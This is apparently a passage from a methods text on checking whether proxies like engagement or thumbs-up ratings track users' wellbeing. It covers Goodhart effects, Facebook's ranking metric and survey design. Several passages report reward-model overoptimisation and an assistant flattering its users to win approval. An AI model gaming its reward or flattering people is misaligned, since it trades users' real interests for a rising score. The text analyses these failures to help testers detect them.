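| 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.29 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.29 |
| 1.9 | 0.1 | −1.66 |

The effect on wellbeing of a little more time with the assistant is 1/*x* − 1/(2 − *x*), which is positive below one hour and negative above it. If early users all spend less than an hour a day with the assistant, a check will show that heavier users are better off, and the proxy will pass. Testing more such users would only make the developer more confident in it. An assistant trained to raise *x* then takes people past one hour, and by an hour and a half it has undone the whole gain. This can happen even if people report their wellbeing accurately, because the proxy leaves out one good and the developer tested it only where that omission did no harm.

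### A theorem about goods left out of the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a general version of this result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). Neth restates and criticises it in *Against Proxy Optimization*. The original proof uses a model that describes the world by *n* numerical features, such as the hours someone spends with friends. True utility depends on all of them, but the proxy depends on only some. Resources are finite, so a cost function rules out some states. Each feature also has a lower bound. Utility, the proxy and the cost are continuous, and each strictly increases with every feature it depends on. The model contains no uncertainty.

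Under these assumptions, if optimisation settles on a state that maximises the proxy, every feature the proxy omits is at its lower bound. If time with friends, for example, were still above its lower bound, cutting it would free resources for more time with the assistant. That would raise the proxy, so the proxy could not have been at its maximum.

This doesn't yet establish that people end up worse off. For that, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition called compactness. It requires that, for any level of utility, the states that reach at least that level within the available resources form a closed and bounded set when the features' lower bounds are ignored. This means nobody can keep trading one feature for another indefinitely without running out of resources or falling below that level. They prove that compactness holds exactly when, for any proxy and any level of utility, however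 low, there is an omitted feature whose lower bound can be set low enough to guarantee that optimisation eventually leaves utility at or below that level.

Neth objects that the condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because the harm depends on how low the bounds are. In the example of the two free hours, suppose the person starts at *x* = 0.5 and their time with friends cannot fall below 0.8 hours. Optimisation then stops at *x* = 1.2, where wellbeing is −0.04, up from −0.29 at the start. If the minimum is 0.1 hours instead, wellbeing falls to −1.66.

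The compactness assumption is too strong because it excludes every utility function that has a minimum. If there is a limit to how badly a life can go, every feasible state has at least that minimum utility, so the set of feasible states with at least that utility is unbounded. Yet optimising a proxy can do harm even when harm has a limit.

Neth suggests replacing compactness with a condition called Actual Balance. It holds when some omitted feature starts above its minimum and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Optimising the proxy must then eventually leave people worse off than not optimising at all. In the example, the condition holds when the floor is 0.1 hours but fails when it is 0.8 hours.

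Actual Balance is the more useful condition for a tester, but it assumes much of the conclusion. The theorem establishes that the omitted feature will fall to its minimum, and Actual Balance assumes that people would be worse off there. Testers need evidence to settle whether the condition holds for a particular assistant. They can list what the proxy leaves out, find out how far each item could fall, and ask people how their lives go when it is low. Neth notes that these results concern the long run and give no rate, so a developer cannot use them to work out how much optimisation is safe.

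### The rise and fall in reward models

In the example of the 100 versions, more selection always increased wellbeing, though by less than the proxy indicated. In the example of the two free hours, wellbeing rose and then fell. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found a rise and fall when they optimised language models against reward models, which predict how people would judge an answer.

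*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, because asking people to judge every answer would have been too expensive. It trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's scores, then optimised a language model against these proxies using either reinforcement learning or best-of-*n*, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Under both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then declined.

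They measured how far optimisation had moved the language model from its starting point by *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The gold score followed these curves:

best-of-*n*: *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*)

Here *α* determines the early gain and *β* determines how quickly it erodes, and both differ between the two methods. Under best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to its starting value at *d* = *α*/*β*. Choosing the best of 100 answers corresponds to a *d* of about 1.9. Using a larger proxy reward model or training it on more data delayed or reduced the decline.

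The experiment is several years old, and it compared one model's scores with another's, so it contains no evidence about anyone's wellbeing. But the shape of its curve has held up. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found a similar decline in newer training methods that don't use a separate reward model. Coste and colleagues (2023) found that optimising cautiously against several reward models at once greatly reduced the problem, but Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that this approach still fails where the models make the same mistakes. Another common precaution is to penalise the system for moving far from its starting point. However, Majka and El-Mhamdi cite a proof that, with heavy-tailed rewards, a system can still reach an arbitrarily high proxy score at a low penalty while its true reward stays low.

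### Acting on a correlation

A developer can also break the link between proxy and wellbeing by intervening to raise the proxy, which Manheim and Garrabrant call causal Goodhart. Suppose people whose lives are going well tend to be in a good mood, and people in a good mood tend to click thumbs-up, so clicks correlate with wellbeing. An assistant that flatters its users lifts their mood directly and gets more clicks, while their jobs, health and friendships stay the same. Once the assistant controls their mood, the clicks no longer carry information about the rest of their lives.

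A developer can more crudely disconnect the proxy from wellbeing by changing how the proxy is measured, for instance by asking for ratings only after cheerful conversations. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a teacher who alters grades.

The correlation may also come from a shared cause. People with more free time may both use an app more and feel happier. If a government gave everybody the same generous amount of free time, many might be better off, but differences in app use would no longer reflect differences in free time. App use would then be a less useful guide to who is happy when the government makes its next decision.

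A survey taken before launch would show a correlation in all of these situations, and a larger survey would only measure it more precisely. To tell the situations apart, the developer has to change the proxy and see whether people's reports change too.

### When the people being measured respond

Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone other than the developer, with their own aims, learns what the proxy rewards. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras. Better evidence comes from Kenya, where Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, paid people according to what an algorithm inferred from their phones. Some aid programmes in poor countries already use phone data to choose recipients, and many lenders use it to set credit limits.

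The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, surveyed them about their income and other characteristics, and installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. In control weeks, everyone received the same payment whatever they did, so the app recorded their natural behaviour. In other weeks, participants earned money for a single randomly chosen behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, which showed how easily people could change it. In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if their phone use resembled that of, for example, a high earner. Financial regulations kept the researchers from lending, so they offered cash rewards modelled on digital loans. The experiment didn't test a real welfare programme, which would usually reward people for looking poor, but such a programme would give people the same reason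 to imitate those it rewards.

The underlying model is short. Let *x* be a person's natural behaviour, let *β* be the payment the rule attaches to each behaviour, and let *C* be how costly each behaviour is for that person to change. The behaviour the app records is then

*x** = *x* + *C*⁻¹*β*.

People do more of whatever the rule rewards, especially when the change is easy. Texting turned out to be much easier to manipulate than calling. The designer could subtract the shift in behaviour if it were the same for everyone, but people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th. A high score therefore partly reflects who someone is and partly how good they are at gaming the rule.

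The researchers randomised whether participants saw the formula. They measured error as the typical difference between what a person received and what their surveyed characteristics warranted. Under a standard rule, the error was $3.78 when the formula was secret and $4.64 when participants could see it, an increase of 23%. The researchers also trained a rule designed to account for manipulation by putting less weight on behaviours that were easy to change. When participants could see that rule's formula, the error was $4.13, which was 9.3% higher than under the secret standard rule.

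The direction of this result is more certain than its size. Earlier drafts reported the two increases as 23% and about 8% (*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, 2020) and as 17% and 6% (*Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, 2023). The phone data was a weak proxy from the start and explained only about 3% of the variation in income. For the income rule alone, the error rose by about 13 cents, which could be due to chance, so the clear finding comes from pooling all the rules.

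Participants who couldn't see the formula often guessed wrong and changed their behaviour in ways it did not reward. Secrecy therefore helped, at least for the weeks of the experiment, but the benefit may not last. Björkegren and colleagues describe a fraudster who studied a lender's approvals for several months using 30 SIM cards, worked out the algorithm and took $30,000 in a day.

Many companies respond to manipulation by retraining on recent data. This did not work in a simulation that the researchers set up so that gaming would do serious damage. The first rule put most of its weight on an easily faked behaviour, people faked it, and retraining moved the weight elsewhere. Once people stopped faking the first behaviour, it looked informative again, and the next round of retraining restored its weight. Each new rule fitted the latest data well, so a developer who judged it by that fit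 would have approved it, but it failed as soon as people responded to it.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Several of these mechanisms operated together at Facebook after it tried to serve wellbeing better. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", particularly between friends and family. He cited research that connecting with people one cares about can be good for wellbeing, and expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

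To act on this aim, Facebook gave each interaction a score, according to internal documents reported by Hagey and Horwitz (2021) in *The Wall Street Journal*. A like earned one point, a reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30. Interactions between people who were close to each other counted for more. The documents also recorded worries inside the company that users were commenting and sharing less, so wellbeing was probably not the only motive.

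In simplified form, a post's expected score per viewer is calculated by multiplying the points for each kind of interaction by the probability that a viewer will respond that way, then adding the results. A like earns 1 point and a long comment earns 30, whether the comment is affectionate or furious. A family photograph that half its viewers like therefore scores 0.5 points per viewer, while a provocative post that only one viewer in 50 argues with at length scores 0.6.

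Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the change favoured divisive posts and that his staff felt pressure to produce bad material. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had shifted to more negative messages. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from about half to 80%, and attributed the shift to the algorithm. Facebook's own researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

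Facebook reduced the advantage its ranking gave to posts likely to spread through resharing, at first for civic and health topics. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change if it would significantly lower the metric for meaningful social interactions. Facebook had adopted that metric to serve wellbeing, but it had become a reason not to correct a problem. Facebook replied that people will exploit any ranking system to some extent, that it employed teams to limit the damage, and that political division had been growing since long before 2018.

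The Polish figure is one party's own estimate, and the party may prefer to blame an algorithm for its tone. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *The Washington Post*, report a more direct test. Facebook originally counted an angry reaction as five likes. When it cut the value to zero in 2020, users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and their activity on the site did not fall. This is good evidence that the angry reactions had been promoting harmful posts, but it doesn't show how users felt about their lives.

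Commenting was probably a reasonable sign of closeness when people commented mainly because they were close. Facebook's ranking then favoured posts that drew comments (the causal mechanism), and publishers learned to produce such posts (the adversarial mechanism).

### What carries over from gamed indicators, and what differs

Many of the same problems affect the official measures described in the previous section. A donor that rewards the province that reports the highest vaccination coverage will tend to pick one whose errors overstate coverage, even if no clerk has lied. English general practices met their 48-hour target at the expense of later appointments, which the target did not cover. Manipulation in Colombia became more precise once officials had the formula, as it did in Kenya.

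But in those cases a tester could look for a person with a motive, such as a mayor facing a close election. ChatGPT started flattering its users, which could happen without anyone at OpenAI wanting it to. Testers can use interviews and audit logs to establish which reward signals a company used, but there may be no intention to deceive for them to find.

Training also searches faster and more widely than an institution does. A health ministry might try a few ways of raising its coverage figures in a year, most of them familiar to an experienced auditor. A training run can compare a very large number of answers in a day, including kinds no tester has thought of, so it is more likely to find answers for which the proxy fails. Neth adds that the same failure then reaches everyone who uses the system. If a developer measured the correlation between the proxy and reported wellbeing before training,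 the result describes the old system's answers, so the developer has to measure it again with people who have used the new system.

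## Collecting reports that can serve as the check

People's reports can expose a faulty proxy only if the survey that collects them doesn't repeat the proxy's errors. A developer can avoid many of these errors through ordinary decisions about wording, sampling and timing, if it makes those decisions before seeing any results.

### Which questions to ask

The single life satisfaction question is the best default. It takes a few seconds to answer, and close to 90% of OECD countries ask it in national surveys, so a developer who copies the wording exactly can compare its users with the wider population. In its 2025 update, the OECD dropped the alternative life satisfaction measures it had once offered alongside this question because they were redundant.

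A single answer is noisy. Researchers estimate the noise by asking the same people again and correlating the two sets of answers. Krueger and Schkade (2008) did this for life satisfaction and daily feelings in *The Reliability of Subjective Well-Being Measures*. Diener, Emmons and colleagues (1985) did it for the five statements of *The Satisfaction With Life Scale*, and Russell (1996) did it for the 20 questions of the *UCLA Loneliness Scale (Version 3)*.

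| Instrument | What people answer | Correlation between the two occasions |
|---|---|---|
| Single life satisfaction question | One question about life as a whole | 0.59 after two weeks |
| Satisfaction With Life Scale | Agreement with five statements, added up | 0.82 after two months |
| UCLA Loneliness Scale | How often they feel, for example, left out | 0.73 after a year |
| Feelings over a day | A diary of the previous day, with feelings rated for each episode | 0.64 after two weeks |

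The figures are only roughly comparable, because the intervals differ and some people's lives changed in between. Krueger and Schkade also offered only four possible answers on life satisfaction, and the 0 to 10 version may be more reliable. The number of respondents needed to detect a given effect is proportional to 1/*ρ*, where *ρ* is the reliability of the measure. If the figures are taken at face value, the single question needs 0.82/0.59, or about 1.4, times as many people as the five statements. Asking it on two occasions and averaging the answers raises its reliability to 2*ρ*/(1 + *ρ*), or 0.74, if the errors on the two occasions are unrelated.

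A stable measure can still be poor at detecting change. One of the five statements is about whether people would change anything if they could live their lives over, and using a new assistant for a month is unlikely to alter the answer. The longer scale is better suited to comparing different people than to a short before-and-after test.

Loneliness questions are useful for companion apps because loneliness is the most obvious thing these apps could improve or worsen. The OECD has not settled whether loneliness is part of subjective wellbeing or a cause of it, and suggests placing such questions after the wellbeing ones. With companion apps, the answers can also mislead, because someone who talks to a chatbot every night may truthfully say they don't lack companionship while seeing fewer and fewer people. A factual question about time spent with others would reveal this.

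In momentary sampling, a phone prompts people at random times and asks how they feel, what they are doing and whom they are with. People don't have to recall past feelings, and the prompts also reach them when they are not using the product. But one moment reveals little about a person's life, so the method needs many prompts, and people tire of them. The OECD recommends that questions about experienced feelings cover no more than the past 24 hours, and that surveys ask about good and bad feelings separately because a person can have plenty of both in a day.

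The position of wellbeing questions in a questionnaire affects the answers, whichever instrument is used. The OECD recommends putting them near the start, after neutral questions about age or household, and never straight after questions about income, politics or discrimination. A developer should likewise ask about people's lives before mentioning the assistant. If it later has to change the wording, it should give the old and new versions to separate random groups at the same time, so that it can tell whether a change in the answers comes from the users or from the new wording.

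### Whom to ask

The OECD rules out asking one member of a household about another's subjective wellbeing. By the same standard, a model's guess at a user's life satisfaction cannot serve as the check. Products for children are harder to check, because the rule also excludes a parent's answer and the OECD designed its questions for adults and older adolescents. It has yet to publish its guidance for younger children.

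The sample should be drawn from a list of people rather than from sessions. Suppose an app has 900 light users who each have two sessions a month and 100 heavy users who each have 30. The heavy users account for 3,000 of the 4,800 sessions, so if the app surveys a random selection of sessions, a tenth of the users supply almost two-thirds of the answers.

The OECD's minimum of 2,000 respondents applies to subjective wellbeing questions in general, including those about yesterday's feelings. If answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of 2,000 answers has a 95% margin of error of about 0.09 points. Comparing the averages of two equal halves of the sample doubles the margin to about 0.18 points, so a smaller difference between them could easily be due to chance.

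If the people who ignore the invitation differ from those who answer, a larger sample does not correct for the difference. A developer can at least compare the two groups' recorded use of the product and offer non-respondents a larger payment to see whether reluctant people give different answers.

Recruiting paid volunteers from an online panel avoids some of this trouble but creates other problems. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk $4.50 for a survey that typically took 36 minutes. Of the 5,970 people who finished it, only 3,358 had answered the necessary demographic questions and passed the quality checks. They were younger and more educated than the US population, and more likely to be unemployed. Volunteers like these are useful for testing the wording of questions, or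 for an experiment that assigns them to use an assistant, but they can't represent the people who already chose to use it.

### People who have left

Surveys of current users miss everyone who has quit. *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) found that people less satisfied with their home, partner or job were more likely to leave within about a year. Products probably lose dissatisfied users in the same way. If those users are also less satisfied with their lives, their departure raises the average life satisfaction among those who remain.

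Suppose 1,000 people use an assistant at the start. Of these, 600 rate their life satisfaction at 7 and 400 rate it at 4, for an average of 5.8. Three months later half of the less satisfied group have quit, and the developer surveys the other 800. If nobody's life has changed, the new average is

(600 × 7 + 200 × 4) / 800 = 6.25.

Reported life satisfaction has risen by 0.45 points although nobody is better off. In general, the false rise is

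*q*(*S* − *L*),

where *q* is the share of users who left, and *S* and *L* are the starting averages of those who stayed and those who left. Here that is 0.2 × (6.25 − 4), or 0.45.

If the assistant had instead made everyone 0.2 points worse off, the average among remaining users would be 6.05. That is still 0.25 above the original figure, so a harmful product would appear to have helped. Conversely, if contented people stop using a companion app while lonely people stay, the average falls even though the app has harmed nobody.

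Comparing the same 800 people at both dates removes the illusion, because their average fell from 6.25 to 6.05. But it leaves out the 200 who left, who may have recovered after quitting or may have quit because the assistant harmed them most. Without their answers, the developer can only place the average for all 1,000 in a range far too wide to be useful, from 4.84 if every leaver would now answer 0 to 6.84 if every leaver would answer 10.

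The developer can fix this by randomly picking perhaps 50 of the people who left and following up with phone calls and offers of payment. If nearly all of them answer, their average is a fair estimate for everyone who left, though a rough one with only 50 people. The developer needs permission to contact people after they close their accounts, so it has to ask at the start.

### When and how often

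More people respond when asked straight after a session, while they still remember the exchange clearly. This is the right time to ask whether the AI's replies were rude or useless, but a bad time to ask about life satisfaction, because a conversation about a break-up can affect the response just as an upsetting survey question would.

An immediate survey also comes too early to detect some harms. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on short-term feedback rewards comfort and convenience, which users notice at once, but overlooks dependence and lost skills, which build up with repeated use. It cites a year-long study of cancer specialists who became more productive early on but gradually lost expertise. The paper is a review and an argument rather than a new trial, and it also cites evidence of lasting benefits, such as less chronic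 loneliness among users of AI companions who already have moderate social networks. The possibility of lasting harms or benefits is a reason to survey people again weeks or months later.

The delay makes the assistant's effect harder to measure, because more people will have quit or stopped answering, and more will have changed jobs, fallen ill or fallen in love. A sensible compromise is to ask people before a change to the product, then about one month and three months after it, on dates unrelated to when they last used the product.

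For national surveys, the OECD recommends collecting its core questions at least once a year, and quarterly if possible. It also advises spreading interviews over the days of the week and holding them in the same season each year, because the day and the season both affect people's answers. A company that changes its model every few weeks needs reports more often than once a year. It can survey a new random group each week, which gives a continuous series without asking anyone too often, and survey some of the same people again for the before-and-after comparison.

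The method of contact should also stay the same. People report higher wellbeing by phone than face to face, and several studies find lower scores on the web than with either method, although the gap may be small. A developer that surveys current users in the app and phones those who have left could mistake this difference for a benefit of leaving.

### Who should collect the answers

IEEE, a professional association of engineers, has published a recommended practice for assessing how AI systems affect human wellbeing, IEEE 7010. According to Havrda and Rakova (2020), in *Enhanced well-being assessment as basis for the practical implementation of ethical*, principles for AI, it asks a developer to carry out four activities and keep repeating them:

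1. Analyse the system's likely effects, with input from users and other people it affects.
2. Build and refine a dashboard of wellbeing indicators.
3. Plan and carry out the collection of data, objective as well as subjective.
4. Analyse the results and use them to improve the system.

Consulting people beyond the users is a strength of Havrda and Rakova's approach. They imagine an assistant that suggests activities for parents and children, and they would involve nurseries, local government and civil society groups as well as parents. One risk they raise is that parents might spend less time with their children, which a satisfied parent might never mention in a product survey.

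But IEEE 7010 is voluntary, and as van der Maden and colleagues note, researchers still doubt whether the existing wellbeing metrics are sufficient. Also, if a developer carrying out the fourth activity keeps adjusting a system until the dashboard improves, the dashboard becomes a target and is no longer an independent check. At least one direct report should therefore be a held-out measure, which nobody uses to train, tune or reward the system.

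For the same reason, the product team shouldn't run the survey. A team whose bonuses depend on the result could, even in good faith, choose a flattering week, drop an awkward question or exclude people who left. Havrda and Rakova propose a testing infrastructure that would involve governments and civil rights organisations in the assessments. A separate research group inside the company is a weaker safeguard, but much better than none.

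### Whether the averages can rank anything

Even if a survey is perfectly sampled, the meaning of its numbers is open to dispute. Averaging answers on a scale from 0 to 10 assumes that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 8 to 9, but the answers show only which ratings are higher.

Bond and Lang argue in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019) that data from these scales can almost never show which of two groups is happier on average. Suppose everyone who uses version A of an assistant answers 6, while half of version B's users answer 3 and half answer 8. A's average is 6 and B's is 5.5. But if the levels of happiness behind the answers 3, 6 and 8 are actually 3, 6 and 12, the answers are still in the right order, yet B's users are happier on average, at 7.5 to A's 6.

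Researchers often respond by assuming that happiness follows a normal distribution in each group and estimating the averages from that. Bond and Lang show that this settles the ranking only if the two groups have exactly the same variance. Let *X* be happiness on the assumed scale, with mean *μ* and SD *σ*. Someone else could equally well measure happiness as exp(*cX*), with *c* greater than 0, which puts everybody in the same order. Its average is

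exp(*cμ* + *c*²*σ*²/2),

which rises with the spread as well as the mean. Take a group with *μ* = 0.2 and *σ* = 1, and another with *μ* = 0 and *σ* = 1.2. The first is happier on the original scale, but with *c* = 1 the averages are 2.01 and 2.05, and the second is happier. If the group with the lower mean has the smaller spread instead, −exp(−*cX*) can reverse the ranking.

In slides from 2015, Bond and Lang point out that this problem arises even if everyone turns feelings into answers in the same way. Random assignment doesn't remove it either. One of their examples is Moving to Opportunity, a US experiment that offered poor families help to move to better-off neighbourhoods. Whether it made people happier depends on whether happiness is normally or lognormally distributed.

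The mathematics is sound, but it shows only that a reversal is possible, not that people use a scale like the one needed to produce it. Kaiser and Oswald provide evidence about the scale people use. They followed people in Britain, Germany and Australia for decades and compared each person's satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health in one year with what they did the next. In 9 of 12 comparisons, a single satisfaction number predicted moves, separations, job changes and hospital stays better than a set of economic and social variables. Most margins were small, but for British job changes the satisfaction number explained 4.4% of the variation, compared with 2.0% for the other variables.

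The chance of leaving also fell almost in a straight line as satisfaction rose, as you would expect if people treat the steps on the scale as roughly equal. This isn't proof, because the tendency to leave might not change in a straight line with how people feel. The questions were about parts of life rather than life as a whole, so the result supports life satisfaction scores less directly.

Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, asked people in Britain and the US to place the numbers 0 to 10 on a line to show how far apart they had felt when answering a life satisfaction question. The responses averaged 0.17 on an index where 0 means equal steps and 1 means a single step takes up the whole scale. They then reanalysed 73 published papers on wellbeing. About 25% of the results could change sign under a plausible spacing, and about 60% could if any spacing were allowed.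 Results from natural experiments and precise estimates were less vulnerable to reversal. Comparisons of size were less robust, so a claim that one version helps twice as much as another is much less secure than a claim that it helps.

Their method gives a tester a simple check. Let *g*ₖ be the size of the step from answer *k* to the next answer up. Then, under any spacing,

difference in averages = Σ *g*ₖ × (A's share above *k* − B's share above *k*).

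If version A has the larger share of users above every point on the scale, A ranks ahead of B however the points are spaced. In the earlier example, A has more users above 5 but B has more above 7, so a different spacing could reverse the ranking. This check assumes that people who give the same answer feel the same, but Bond and Lang's objection also covers differences between those people. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that these differences mattered little in practice, since a continuous scale gave almost the same results as the 11-point one.

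Benjamin and colleagues address a separate problem, which is that one person's 70 may be another's 80. They asked their paid volunteers calibration questions, which should have the same true answer for everybody, such as how dark a grey circle is on a scale from 0 to 100. If one person rates the same circles higher than another does, the difference probably comes from how they use the scale. The researchers describe each person's scale use with two numbers:

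report = *a* + *b* × (what the average respondent would report),

where *a* shifts all of a person's answers up or down and *b* stretches or compresses them. With only a few calibration questions, *a* and *b* are too uncertain to correct one person's score, so the method corrects averages, variances and correlations for groups.

The correction barely changed how life satisfaction differed between demographic groups, but changed several of the differences in anxiety. This correction and one for random error in the answers together cut the estimated variance of wellbeing between people by more than half. About half of the variation in *a* persisted when people answered again around seven weeks later, so comparing people with their own earlier answers removes only part of the problem. Random assignment makes groups alike in scale use at the start, but an assistant that calls everything amazing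 might change what its users mean by an 8. Calibration questions in the follow-up survey could detect this.

The method assumes that people rate their lives in much the same way as they rate circles. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that about three-fifths of the differences in scale use are common to all kinds of question, so the correction misses the rest. A reviewer in The Unjournal's evaluation of *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* called the method a major innovation but wanted more diverse and reliable samples. The method also doesn't cover every habit of scale use. Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that some people, more often those with less education, use only a few focal values of the scale, which has led researchers to underestimate how much income matters. These values appear as peaks in a chart of all the answers but are hidden in an average.

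### A specification for a usable survey

- **Wording.** Before the product changes, the survey team records the exact questions, the dates, the sample and the main comparison with someone outside the product team. Life satisfaction comes first, then the question about whether the things people do are worthwhile, then one about the product's most likely harm. Questions about the product come after these, and a few calibration questions come last.
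- **Sample.** The team draws names from everyone who had an account on a fixed date before the change, with an equal chance for each person, and asks for permission to contact them if they leave.
- **Timing.** It asks the same people before the change, one month after and three months after, by the same method each time and never in response to a session.
- **Leavers.** It keeps everyone in the sample whether or not they still use the product, and pursues a random group of those who don't reply. It publishes the response rate for current users and leavers separately.
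- **Separation.** People whose pay and promotion do not depend on the product collect and store the answers. The product team receives only group results, after the analysis is final, and nobody uses the answers to train the system or choose between versions.
- **Reporting.** The team publishes the share of people who gave each answer as well as the average, so that others can test whether a different spacing of the scale would reverse the result.

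## Comparing the proxy with reports across people and groups

The easiest check is to compare the proxy with direct reports from the same people. It needs no experiment or change to the product, and the developer usually has the proxy in its logs already. The tester first calculates the correlation across everyone and corrects it for noise in both measures. The tester then repeats the comparison within each person over time and within subgroups, and finally looks closely at people with extreme proxy values.

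### Recorded use and reported wellbeing among Claude users

Anthropic, which develops the Claude assistant, published a check of this kind, *Wellbeing and AI use*, on 2 December 2026. The company surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March and 624 of them again in September, and compared their answers with usage records from their accounts. The questions covered life satisfaction, capabilities (how able people feel), self-knowledge, relationships and intentional use (whether people turn to AI by choice and feel in control of it).

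Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*, and a Chinese digest of the full report, 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), give the main results.

| Reported measure | Positive answers in March | Correlation with amount of use on Claude.ai | Correlation with intentional use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | 70% | Almost none | 0.17 |
| Capabilities | 92% | Almost none | 0.21 |
| Self-knowledge | 85% | Almost none | 0.36 |
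| Relationships | 60% | Almost none | 0.29 |

"Amount of use" here covers active minutes, active days, number of conversations and time since joining. For a correlation near zero, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 / √(*n* − 3),

where *n* is the number of people. With 2,192 people this comes to 0.04. If the measured correlation is zero, the true one probably lies between −0.04 and 0.04, and someone whose use is a full SD above average would differ from the average user by at most 0.04 SDs of reported wellbeing. Engagement therefore fails as a proxy for these people, at least as a straight-line measure. Among users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, heavier use went with slightly higher life satisfaction, but people with higher incomes may both use the tool more and be more satisfied with their lives.

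The margin of error accounts for chance but not for how participants were selected. They were paid volunteers, and Infobae's *Uno de cada cuatro jóvenes dice que hace algo peor* (2026) notes that heavy and paying users were overrepresented. The study also had no comparison group of people who don't use Claude, so it could not detect a benefit or harm that all users share. Participants' life satisfaction was close to that of the general public, but Anews reports that Anthropic cautioned that the surveys used different questions and scales.

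The figures for intentional use look much better than those for amount of use, but the comparison favours intentional use. Anthropic took the amount of use from its logs, while people reported their intentions and their wellbeing in the same questionnaire, so a tendency to give high scores would raise both. The two answers also overlap somewhat in content, since people who are clear about what they want are likely to say that they use AI deliberately. Age could also account for part of the link, because younger participants reported both lower wellbeing and less intentional use.

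Anthropic wrote its own questions instead of using validated scales. Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers, told Al Jazeera that it would have been "fairly easy to employ psychometrically validated measures". The lack of validation weakens comparisons with other surveys more than it weakens the near-zero result. That result would be in doubt if the questions were too poor to detect any relationship, but they did detect one with intentional use.

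### Correcting for noisy measures

Random error in either measure pulls a correlation towards zero. If *ρ*ₚ and *ρ*ᵣ are the reliabilities of the proxy and the report, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(*ρ*ₚ*ρ*ᵣ).

Suppose the true correlation is 0.6, the proxy has a reliability of 0.9 and the report has a reliability of 0.7. The observed correlation is then 0.6 × √(0.9 × 0.7), or about 0.48. A tester who sees 0.48 can divide it by the same square root to recover the 0.6.

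The tester can use the full correction to judge whether the proxy measures the right quantity. But a developer optimises the proxy with its noise included, so to judge the proxy as it will be used, the tester should correct only for noise in the report. That gives 0.48/√0.7, or about 0.57.

Noise can't easily explain Anthropic's near-zero result. Even if its life satisfaction score were only as reliable as the single question in Krueger and Schkade's study (0.59), and its usage records had a reliability of 0.9, correcting for both would widen the range of −0.04 to 0.04 only to about −0.06 to 0.06.

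The correction assumes that the two measures share no error. If they do share error, as when a good mood raises both, the observed correlation is already too high, and dividing it by a number below 1 raises it further. Testers therefore need to remove shared error first. Anthropic's researchers tried to do this for intentional use by allowing for people who rate everything highly. 虎嗅网 reports that the links with self-knowledge and relationships stayed fairly clear, but those with capabilities and life satisfaction weakened. Testers should also publish the uncorrected correlation, because assuming a low enough reliability can make a weak proxy look adequate.

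### The same people six months later

People who use an assistant differently also differ in temperament, income and how they use a survey scale. Correlating the change in each person's proxy with the change in their report removes the effect of anything about them that stayed constant.

It also removes much of the signal. If a measure has the same spread and the same reliability *ρ* on both occasions, and the two sets of scores correlate at *s*, the reliability of the change is

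(*ρ* − *s*) / (1 − *s*).

If a self-report has a reliability of 0.8 and correlates at 0.7 with the same person's report six months later, the change between the two reports has a reliability of only 0.33. If the change in use has a reliability of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.15 between the change in use and the change in reports would appear as about 0.08. With Anthropic's 624 returning participants, the margin of error is also about 0.08, so the study could easily have missed a relationship of this size.

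Changes in use mostly had no clear relation to changes in wellbeing. Only the capabilities score fell significantly, from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale. People who used Claude more in September than in March felt, if anything, slightly more capable, but Anews reports that this result was not significant after the study's broadest statistical correction.

Only 28% of the original participants returned. Diario TI's *Anthropic* reports that people who had cut their use of Claude dropped out more often. Their absence could bias the comparison, just as leaving out people who quit can bias a survey of current users.

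The answers of those who stayed also need careful interpretation. People who said that one of their skills had deteriorated since they began using AI did not rate their own capabilities significantly lower than other people rated theirs. Anthropic suggests that people may count what they can do with AI among their own abilities. A question about capability does not separate what people can do with AI from what they can do without it, so a developer who wants to know what users can do unaided would have to test them.

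### Groups for whom the same score means something different

An overall correlation of zero can hide a positive relationship in one group and a negative one in another. Averages can also hide whose reports are changing. Reported capabilities fell by 0.09 points among all of Anthropic's returning participants but by 0.27 among those aged 18 to 24, while the changes among those aged 35 and over were small enough to be due to chance. A quarter of the youngest group mentioned a skill that had got worse, compared with 7% of people aged 45 and over. Many young people start a course or a job in September, which may explain some of the fall.

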